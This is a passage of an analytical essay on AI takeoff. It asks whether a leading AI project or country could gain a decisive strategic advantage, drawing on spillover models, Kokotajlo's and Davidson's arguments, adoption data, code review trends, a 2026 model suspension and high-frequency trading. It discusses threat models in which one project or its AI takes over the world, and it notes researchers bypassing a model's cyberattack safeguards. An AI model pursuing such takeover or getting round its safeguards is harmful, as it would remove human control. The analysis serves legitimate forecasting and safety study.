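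In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) adds spillover to a model of two rival countries to study how long an agreement to pause AI could last, which depends on how quickly a follower could catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a halted leader. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Under these assumptions, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader, and this learning closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month. Nobody has measured either figure, and Gan presents his numbers as a scenario.

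Even so, they are useful for testing the simple model. If a follower at human speed also closes 11 per cent of the gap each month, it crosses the threshold after about a month instead of three, and the capability gap falls from 7.5 research-years to 2.6. The effect is this large because the follower has more to copy as the leader pulls away. After the follower crosses the threshold, if both run at the same speed, copying alone halves the gap about every six and a half months. That is slow during a takeoff, since the leader does fifteen research-years of work in six months.

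Gan also assumes that research speeds up tenfold over the takeoff as AI improves. At full speed, his leader takes about fifteen months to cover the first half of the distance from an AI that automates programming to one that outdoes the best human experts, and about three months to cover the second half. Under his growth law, a follower that was identical to the leader but six months behind, and copied nothing, would trail by 6 per cent of that distance at the beginning and about 70 per cent at the end, though it would still be six months behind.

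### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction of it

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff. His argument challenges Tomasik more directly than Bostrom's does, because Kokotajlo grants that many projects would advance together. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He nevertheless estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or its AI, would be able to take over the world.

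He starts with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He concludes that on several occasions in the past three centuries, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. Thirty years of progress would take three years at ten times the pace, and about four months at a hundred times. Leads of about that length are already fairly common in technology.

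Kokotajlo's model is meant to show that one project can get ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to the usual objection. Each project publishes or hoards each discovery it makes, and it can use everything public plus its own hoard. No project can use another's secrets, so the one with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even though the others together discover far more. If having more discoveries also helps a project make new ones, its lead grows.

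He expects leaks and spying to increase only a little while research accelerates, since companies will still consist of people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thinks investors or governments would support a project for several years while it sold nothing. In his scenario, the leader begins a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months, but by then six months equals 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range is miscalculated, because at ten to a hundred times the pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years. It reaches the thirty years he needs only if progress is at least sixty times faster.

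A few months later Kokotajlo found a much more serious flaw. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in calendar time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The original argument holds in this case, because a constant lag in calendar time amounts to more and more progress. But suppose the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 per cent from public research open to everyone. Most of the acceleration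 then comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

When all research speeds up, the leader's stock of private ideas gives it a shorter lead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 public and 10 private, while a follower gains only the public ones. A stock of 270 private ideas then puts the leader three years ahead. If all research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 900 ideas a year, and the same stock is a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need 2,700 private ideas. It would now gain 100 of those a year, so collecting the rest would take more than 24 years.

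We can make the same point with *L* and *F*. Let *h* be the share of its progress that the leader makes in-house and keeps secret. The follower receives the rest, (1 − *h*) × *L*, and adds its own research at human speed, so *F* = (1 − *h*) × *L* + 1. The results below use *L* = 30 and *d* = 0.25, as before.

| Share of the leader's progress made in-house (*h*) | Follower's speed (*F*) | Capability gap in research-years |
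|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 22 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 16 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 4 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 7.5 |

A leader that makes half of its progress in secret ends up with less than twice its original head start. The gap becomes large only when the leader makes nearly all the progress itself. In his original argument, Kokotajlo in effect assumed the case in the bottom row, although he had described the scenario as widely distributed.

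In-house shares have often been small. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik gives the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which about fifteen people built in roughly four years using tools that millions of others had developed. But these small shares come from research by people, who publish a great deal. A project whose AIs did most of its research could have a much larger in-house share, since it wouldn't depend on outside talent and could keep its findings to itself. The later rows of the table are therefore more likely to apply to such a project than to an ordinary technology company.

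Kokotajlo told a commenter that his core argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely the takeoff is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to keep a lead. This is nearly Tomasik's position, though Kokotajlo reached it while trying to defend a rival view.

In his review, he still holds that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff and that leads of this length are common enough. He no longer claims that a project could easily keep such a lead while everything around it accelerated. He also thinks that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The table doesn't support this, because a 30 per cent share turns a quarter of a research-year into only about a third. For his conclusion to hold,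 the lead would have to compound in some way that the table leaves out.

One of Kokotajlo's commenters offered another defense of part of the argument. Technical progress might speed up far more than leaking and spying, which depend on people, and hoarding would then become easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations, but he wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the shrinking of leads.

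### Why the shape of growth matters

Whether a lead compounds depends on how a project's growth rate changes with its capability. Suppose two projects start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0 and follow the same growth law, with no spillover between them. Let *x* be capability and *t* time in arbitrary units. We compare the projects at *t* = 0.9.

| Growth law | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
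|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: d*x*/d*t* = 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Exponential: d*x*/d*t* = *x* | 2.7 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Hyperbolic: d*x*/d*t* = *x*² | 110 | 10 | 1,000% |

In each of the three cases the calendar lag is constant, at a value between 0.09 and 0.1. Under linear growth the leader's percentage lead shrinks. Under exponential growth a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent. Under the hyperbolic law, whose solution is *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*), the leader's share of the total rises from 52 per cent to 92 per cent, because whoever has more also grows at a higher percentage rate. The leader's curve becomes vertical at *t* = 0.91 and the follower's at *t* = 1, so the law can't hold indefinitely, but it can hold long enough for the leader to pull far ahead.

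Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the conditions under which AI research might grow like this. Many recent models start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of technology and *N* the number of researchers. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ*N*^λ *A*^(1−β).

Here δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate more of each other's work as their number grows, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

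Suppose AIs do the research, and let *A* be their efficiency, meaning how much research work they do with a given amount of computing power. On fixed hardware, the effective number of researchers, *N*, is proportional to *A*, so the power of *A* on the right-hand side becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the power is greater than 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, the power is 0.9, and the leader's percentage advantage slowly shrinks. Whether leads widen or narrow therefore depends on a small difference between two quantities that are hard to measure.

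Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Under d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for instance, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If two projects start at 11 and 10, the leader's level is nearly seven times its rival's after three units of time. Ord doesn't work out such a race, but he warns that AIs improving AIs would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

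He is more doubtful about vertical growth because of what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to use one AI to produce its successor. If every generation takes, say, three months to train and test, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. When it can't shrink any further, faster-than-exponential growth is likely to end. But a follower one generation behind may still be badly outclassed, since each generation could be a bigger step than the last.

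Another objection is that AIs can't yet do all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from its efficiency at those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that nobody has automated eventually limit overall progress. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it is Amdahl's law applied to growth. The leader would get a burst of progress and then have to wait, which would give followers time to reach the same bottleneck. Sustained faster-than-exponential growth requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

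There is some historical evidence for both sides. Tom Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of the world economy has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop that operated for most of that time: more output meant more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if more output could again lead to more workers.

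### Could one country outgrow the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he presents as speculative, Davidson considers how such growth would change the balance between countries, leaving military force aside. He argues that if AI and robots can do all work, growth may become hyperbolic, and whichever economy is ahead would then produce a growing share of world output, eventually more than 99 per cent. He acknowledges that most economists expect no large acceleration, and the argument does not apply if growth stays exponential.

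The first difficulty Davidson considers is trade. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, and the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc of all the others unless its share rose above half. Davidson thinks its lead in AI might raise its share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

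No country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for computer chips, for example, runs through many countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But an economy that doubled every few weeks or months would soon make up the loss, so a country seeking dominance might accept it, or negotiate better terms by threatening to end trade.

He finds spillover a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century when they grew far faster than the United States. Even a little information can help them a lot. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing power to think, and this made it much easier for others to build something similar. Once the leader sells robots abroad, buyers can take them apart to learn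 how they work.

The leader would also have commercial reasons to sell AI abroad. AI's thinking is worth most when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are in other countries. Davidson expects American companies to compete fiercely to sell AI to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new machines in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. He thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or as part of an effort with its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries.

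Another objection is political. If 51 people out of a hundred can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited into the first bloc might foresee this and refuse. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

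He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, and he isn't sure any country would make that effort. He also considers a country that uses a temporary lead to seize the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could stay ahead permanently, even after others had copied all its technology.

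These are countries, while P3 is about a project. Davidson thinks it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion. In his example, the company starts with $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the machines can copy themselves every month, it ends with $512 trillion. If copying takes a year, as he estimated for the period just after AI reaches human level, it ends with about $1.7 trillion. He later judged the faster rate more plausible because he expected the company's AI to be well beyond human level by then.

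In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objected that Davidson had overestimated how easy copying would be. He argued that if a leading country is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers working at human speed will still need months or years to take a new product apart and make their own version, by which time it will be obsolete. Davidson asked why copying should speed up any less than inventing, when AIs would be doing both.

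They had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was imagining human engineers, with an *F* of about 1, and Davidson was imagining engineers with AIs nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo accepted that copying could be almost a hundred times faster in Davidson's case but thought it was the wrong case to consider. They then discussed a follower whose AI is six months out of date. Kokotajlo guessed that the leader would do research about a hundred times faster than such a follower, based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that he had co-written. Davidson estimated that in a takeoff like that, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He agreed that copying might then be too slow, though he expected followers to get equally good AI once the leader's rapid software progress ended.

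These estimates all assume that the follower has to use its own AI. Davidson pointed out that the follower might be able to rent the leader's. If two American projects were evenly matched, competition might push them to sell access, and a German company could then copy American technology using the same AI that had designed it. A single project far ahead would have a strong incentive to forbid this. Kokotajlo expects such a project to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best.

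## What it means for a society to be already digital

A digital society helps the leader's rivals only if it raises *F*, their research speed before they cross the threshold. Tomasik requires only that "enough of society" be digital. In the everyday sense, society has been digital for decades, since nearly every office in a rich country runs on computers. But this raises *F* very little, because the people using those computers still think at human speed. For P4 to support the conclusion, the digital part of society must be fast in a way that would help someone keep up with the leading AI project. Four conditions seem necessary for this.

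| Condition | An example that meets it | An example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The work runs at machine speed | A bank's software checks card payments for fraud | A lawyer types a contract into a word processor |
| Decisions do not wait for a human | An exchange halts trading automatically when prices fall too fast | A software company lets no change through until a colleague has read it |
| The speed is aimed at the task that matters | Agents write and test code for AI research | Programs trade shares |
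| Its users control it | A company runs a model on its own machines | A company rents a model that the owner can switch off |

A rival can do well on three of these and still be slow. A company with ten thousand fast agents is hardly faster than its managers if they have to approve every step, and it can't use those agents if its supplier cuts it off.

### How much work has moved to machines

Language models are an obvious candidate today for P4's human-inspired subroutines, since they do pieces of office work without being whole persons. The official American figures on AI use come from a survey that the Census Bureau sends to a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20 to 23 per cent expected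 to be using it six months later. Earlier figures from the same survey aren't comparable because until November 2025 it asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms use it, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Your AI Reference (2026), reporting on the bureau's review, gives 37 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and nearly 40 per cent for the information sector. Workers seem more likely to use AI than firms are. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of people who use generative AI for work at about 41 per cent in November 2025. In a survey of executives at some 6,000 firms in the United States,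 Britain, Germany and Australia, described in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), 69 per cent of firms used AI of some kind.

These numbers don't measure speed. A firm may count as an AI user because one manager uses a chatbot to reword emails. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 89 per cent reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years.

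Surveys on whether people let AI work unsupervised are more relevant to P4, and their figures are low. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which only 6 per cent of the small-business workers who used AI had it run whole workflows with minimal human involvement. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 86 per cent of small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, but only 18 per cent used agents. Neither group is representative of the whole economy, and small firms may be slower than most to hand work over to AI.

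On these figures, only some parts of American society in 2026 were digital in P4's sense. But P4 doesn't depend on adoption in restaurants. If the question is whether anyone can keep up with the leading AI project, the relevant adoption is in software development, where it went much further.

### Faster coding and slower releases

Software is also where we can best see what happens when machines do part of a job at machine speed and people do the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many people quietly using AI too.

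The tools came in three generations. The earliest completed the line a programmer was typing, later ones were agents that worked alongside the programmer, and the newest carried out whole tasks independently and returned the results. The table shows how adopting all three affected successive stages of the work. A *commit* is a saved bundle of related changes, a *pull request* is a request for colleagues to accept changes into the shared code, and a *release* is a finished version for users.

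| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. The seventeenfold gain at the top of the table supports this, but the gain at the bottom is only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and there isn't enough data to tell which.

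Their explanation is that each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and that neither is a good substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when two inputs are useless except in fixed proportions and grows as one becomes able to replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. Let *X* be the amount of work arriving at a stage and *H* the human effort there, both equal to 1 before AI arrives. If the two have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the sums simple), the output of the stage is

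*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *X* while *H* stays at 1 raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 26 per cent, and so would an unlimited supply of code. Amdahl's law has the same form with an exponent of −1 instead of −3, and under it an unlimited supply would double output. So the human stages of software production seem to limit output even more than one would expect from the hours they take, perhaps because more code is of little use until someone has understood it.

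One mid-sized software firm appears to have doubled its developers' output with AI. Its chief technology officer set that goal for several hundred engineers in June 2025, gave them a year to reach it, and named merged pull requests as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the firm later reversed stayed flat.

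The company managed this largely by having software do the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Each human reviewer had twice as many requests to handle and coped mainly by commenting less. The share of requests that received a review with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment held steady at about half.

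The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The company study, by He and colleagues, counted pull requests, and at that stage Demirer and colleagues also found that output more than doubled. The losses in the table come later, at projects and releases, which the company study didn't measure. It also didn't measure the value of the added code, and a count of reversals would miss many slow-growing defects. The company was a favourable case, with no limits on its spending on tools. By the end it was paying $856 per developer per month for one coding agent, up from $42 nine months earlier. Some of the rise in output reflected firm-wide changes, and the most cautious estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

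Still, the case suggests that whether decisions wait for a human depends partly on what the software can do and partly on how much unchecked work an organisation will accept. AI developers also seem to be accepting more unchecked work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who was contributing. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent, though it had already been only about 50 per cent for them in early 2024, before such agents existed.

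Human bottlenecks weaken P4 when the leader has stopped waiting for people and its rivals haven't. If they all wait at the same step, *L* and *F* are both low and the ratio between them, which determines how a lead grows, stays near one. In the earlier example, the leader has a head start of a quarter of a research-year and works at thirty times human speed. If the follower's research speeds up only as much as releases did, by a factor of 1.3, the gap grows to 5.8 research-years, not much smaller than the 7.5 it would be if the follower had no AI. If the follower's research speeds up as much as commits did, the gap is 2.7. A cautious follower therefore falls further behind, which gives everyone in the race some reason to review less.

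### What the speed is for

Bostrom gives a reason to think that even a society full of fast minds would give rivals little help. The outside world may have far more research ability than the leading project, but most of it is used for other work. The project can then put more effort into its own system than the rest of the world does, and so pull ahead. Suppose there are 100,000 fast digital researchers outside the project and 1,000 inside. If only 500 of the outsiders work on general AI, the project outnumbers them two to one. The other 99,500 may work a thousand times faster than people could, but that doesn't affect the race if they are designing drugs or auditing accounts.

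In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik replies with the example of Watson, a quiz-playing computer. About fifteen people built it using tools made by millions of others, hardly any of whom had such a computer in mind, so research that wasn't aimed at Watson still helped produce it. Tomasik adds that Watson was a far smaller step than the one a project would need to take over the world. He thinks one of the main disagreements between believers in hard and soft takeoff is over how many people such a step requires.

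The reply works well against the idea of a small team that needs no outside help, but it defends P4 less well. The Watson case shows that a leader draws on unfocused work by outsiders, which it can do whether or not a rival is close behind. Rivals benefit because they can use the same tools, and this keeps the leader's in-house share of progress small. Once a project's own AIs write most of its tools, that protection weakens and Bostrom's point regains much of its strength.

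But a digital researcher with general abilities could change fields, since at a thousandfold speedup three subjective years of study take about a day. How such minds use their speed depends on whether their owners notice the race and want to enter it. A subroutine that detects card fraud can't change fields, however fast it runs. This is awkward for Tomasik's argument, because P4 relies mainly on subroutines and not on digital humans.

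However, AI has spread furthest in programming, which is also a large part of AI research, and this helps Tomasik's argument. He quotes an online commenter, HungryHobo, who expected this and argued that whatever would help a nearly human-level AI write software would probably already be in the tools that ordinary programmers use. Unlike a bank with good fraud detection, an ordinary software company with good coding agents could turn some of its speed towards AI research if it had the chips and the people to direct it.

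"The task that matters" also need not be AI research. Tomasik imagines a narrow AI that has learned expert military planning from war games and helps people respond to a rogue AI. Such a tool would not change *F*, but it might stop a leader from turning a research lead into control over others, which is the outcome P3 describes. Speed aimed at defence therefore matters in P4, even in a society that has given up on catching the leader.

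### Owned speed and rented speed

Most users of advanced AI rent access to models that run on someone else's machines. While the service runs, they can work as fast as an owner would, but they can lose access. On 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government ordered the company to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees.

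Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes an order under export-control powers that reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. It disputed that the finding justified a withdrawal and said other models on the market could do the same things.

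Access returned on 1 July, after nineteen days, but not to everybody at once. DW reported that a small group of American cybersecurity firms had got Mythos 5 back the week before. The settlement limited that model to approved organisations in the United States. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went to a restricted group for two weeks that summer, and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing who gets early access. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) considers the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

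The interruption did little immediate damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, as Gartner points out, so few organisations had come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers fell back on slightly weaker AI rather than working at human speed. A similar interruption would do far more damage in a society that had reorganised itself around its fastest minds. If the leader kept using its best model internally while its customers lost theirs, then in nineteen days at thirty times human speed it would do more than a year and a half of research, while a customer with only its own staff would do nineteen days' worth.

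The case is more troubling for P4 because Anthropic wanted to keep selling, which means that even a willing supplier doesn't guarantee access. Davidson and Kokotajlo both saw reasons for a project far ahead to keep its best AI to itself, and the June order shows that a government can make that choice for it. A foreign rival is especially exposed, since the order was aimed at foreigners and reached Americans only because the company couldn't tell the two groups apart.

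Renting the leader's model could also expose a competitor's research to the leader. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for thirty days to catch misuse. A rival laboratory that did its research on the leader's model would leave a month of its work on the leader's servers and would have to trust the leader not to look at it.

Control comes in degrees. A company that holds its own copy of a model but rents the chips still depends on the chips' owner. A company that owns both can't suddenly lose the speed it has, though it may depend on others for the next version and slowly fall behind. A society whose subroutines all run on the leader's servers is digital by any ordinary standard and might fully meet the other three conditions, but it would have the leader's speed only as long as the leader, or the leader's government, allowed it.

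### A market where every serious rival is fast

Share trading is a test of the whole argument, because every serious competitor already operates at machine speed. People on trading floors still handled most transactions as late as the 1990s. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and the fastest firms, known as *high-frequency traders*, act within millionths of a second.

Much of the competition between fast trading firms consists of *latency races*. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. Funds that track the same index should now cost more, but for an instant some are still offered at the old price. Fast firms rush to buy at that price, while the firms that made the offers rush to cancel them. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one by one, so whoever comes first gets everything. One firm would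 win even if all of them saw the news at the same moment and used identical machines.

For a long time nobody could measure these races, because ordinary market data record only successful orders. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained data that also include the failed ones. The London Stock Exchange gave them every message about the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. This came to 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to NBER's summary of the work, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. A race appears in the messages as one successful attempt and others that arrive too late.

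Firms raced to trade each of the hundred largest companies' shares an average of 537 times a day, about once a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 per cent of the trading volume in those shares, but the average race was worth only about £2, or around £1,000 per company per day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Other investors bear the cost, because anyone who offers to trade has to allow for the chance that a faster firm will accept the offer after it has gone out of date. Removing the races, for example by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, would cut the market's cost of liquidity (roughly, what investors pay to trade at once) by 17 per cent.

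As a test of P3 and P4, this case supports Tomasik's view in one respect, because speed alone has not let any one trader take over the market. The traders' work runs at machine speed, and no person approves each order. They all compete for the same prize, and they own their algorithms and much of their equipment, though they have to buy data feeds and space near the exchange's computers.

The gains are concentrated in a few firms, however. The top three won about 55 per cent of the races and lost about 66 per cent, so in at least a fifth of races one of the three beat another. The top six won 82 per cent. Those six took about 80 per cent of the outdated offers that were traded on, while firms outside the group had posted 58 per cent of them. Many of the losing firms used computers too, but they were slightly slower, and in this market a firm that is a hundred-thousandth of a second late misses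 the trade entirely.

So one competitor can take a whole prize even when its rivals are nearly as fast. No competitor dominates here because the prizes are small, there are hundreds of them a day, and each race starts level. Chance also plays a part, since in about 4 per cent of races the exchange's systems process the winning message first even though it arrived second.

### The flash crash

Tomasik uses the same market to make a more hopeful point, taken from Bostrom, that fast systems can contain the trouble that other fast systems cause. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices had already lost over 4 per cent when they suddenly dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to the official report by the SEC, the American securities regulator, and its counterpart for futures.

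An ordinary trade by a single firm trying to protect itself against falling prices triggered the flash crash. At 2:32 in the afternoon, the firm's program began selling 75,000 E-Minis, a popular futures contract on the S&P 500. By 2:45, according to the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), it had sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, and investors wanted to sell 30,000 more contracts than other investors wanted to buy. Fast traders passed about 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in some 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

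Then the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. According to the exchange's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010), this triggered an automatic rule that stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds, from 2:45:28 to 2:45:33. No person could have stopped trading in time. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb because, as the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), explained, traders had had a chance to enter new orders and change or cancel old ones. The pause was very long for the machines, at least half a million times the usual winning margin in a London race.

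The pause, a rule that people had written in advance for machines to carry out, ended the slide in futures but not the whole crisis. According to FOW, a second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, was beginning at about the same moment, and the original program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. High-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although most American financial advisers blamed them and computerised trading in a poll that June. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that they behaved as they had on the previous three days. Their usual trading was not enough to stop the fall, however.

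That rule worked because everyone who traded the contract had to use one exchange, which could stop and restart trading for all of them at the same time. AI development has no equivalent exchange. The closest thing to a circuit breaker in 2026 was the order of 12 June, which stopped two models from one company, left its competitors' models running and took nineteen days to reverse.

The traders' machines are also very narrow. A program that wins latency races can't design a better chip, write its own successor or raise an army. Engineers have to improve it, and they work at human speed. Aquilina and colleagues note that in about a decade, firms went from measuring their races in thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths, using microwave links, undersea cables and a great deal of skilled labour. That is fast progress compared with most industries, but far short of a takeoff.

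The most important difference between trading and AI research is that winning a race earns a trader about £2 but doesn't make the trader's computers faster, while an AI project that is ahead may gain a better researcher. If each win made a trader's computers 1 per cent faster, a firm that won every race in a single company's shares would be about two hundred times faster by the end of the day.

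## Whether the first project to emulate a human brain would pull ahead

A society full of digital humans would satisfy P4 better than any collection of subroutines would. A digital human could do whatever the original person could do, including AI research. But until others catch up, only the first project to make a digital human would have such workers.

Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman argued about this on 22 November 2008. Shulman was later a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI. Their two blog posts and the comments on them are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a 2013 collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

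### A lead of about a year

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" argues that a digital human would be of little use if it cost more than a person's wage, but that exclusive rights to a cheaper one would be worth many trillions of dollars. As long as an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success costs a trillion dollars, Hanson expects nobody to fund it, because investors can't tell a feasible project from the many crazy ones. Once an attempt costs less than a billion dollars, he expects dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid.

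Hanson can't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so the rivals of the first group to succeed would probably be working along similar lines. News of the success would bring them enormous investment. He finds it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead".

The first digital human would also be very expensive. The leader would spend its year trying out shortcuts in the software and checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expects the cost to fall quickly by several factors of ten, then more slowly. Meanwhile another group could take the lead, since different groups might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell emulations, and to make them really cheap. Selling would increase the risk of leaks, but he thinks the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept the product. He expects a leading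 nation to dominate the world no more than Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

He also appeals to history. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans invented. The first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them, and he expects emulation to leak the same way.

James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post for the debate, expected the first digital human to be slow as well as expensive, perhaps needing ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of computers at off-peak times for the thousand hours it needed to prove that the digital human worked. If Miller is right, P1 is false of the first digital human, and the leader would have no speedup to exploit for part of the follower's calendar lag. Miller was still worried,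 because everyone would see that digital humans were coming, and he suspected that governments would spend trillions on crash programmes to build them first.

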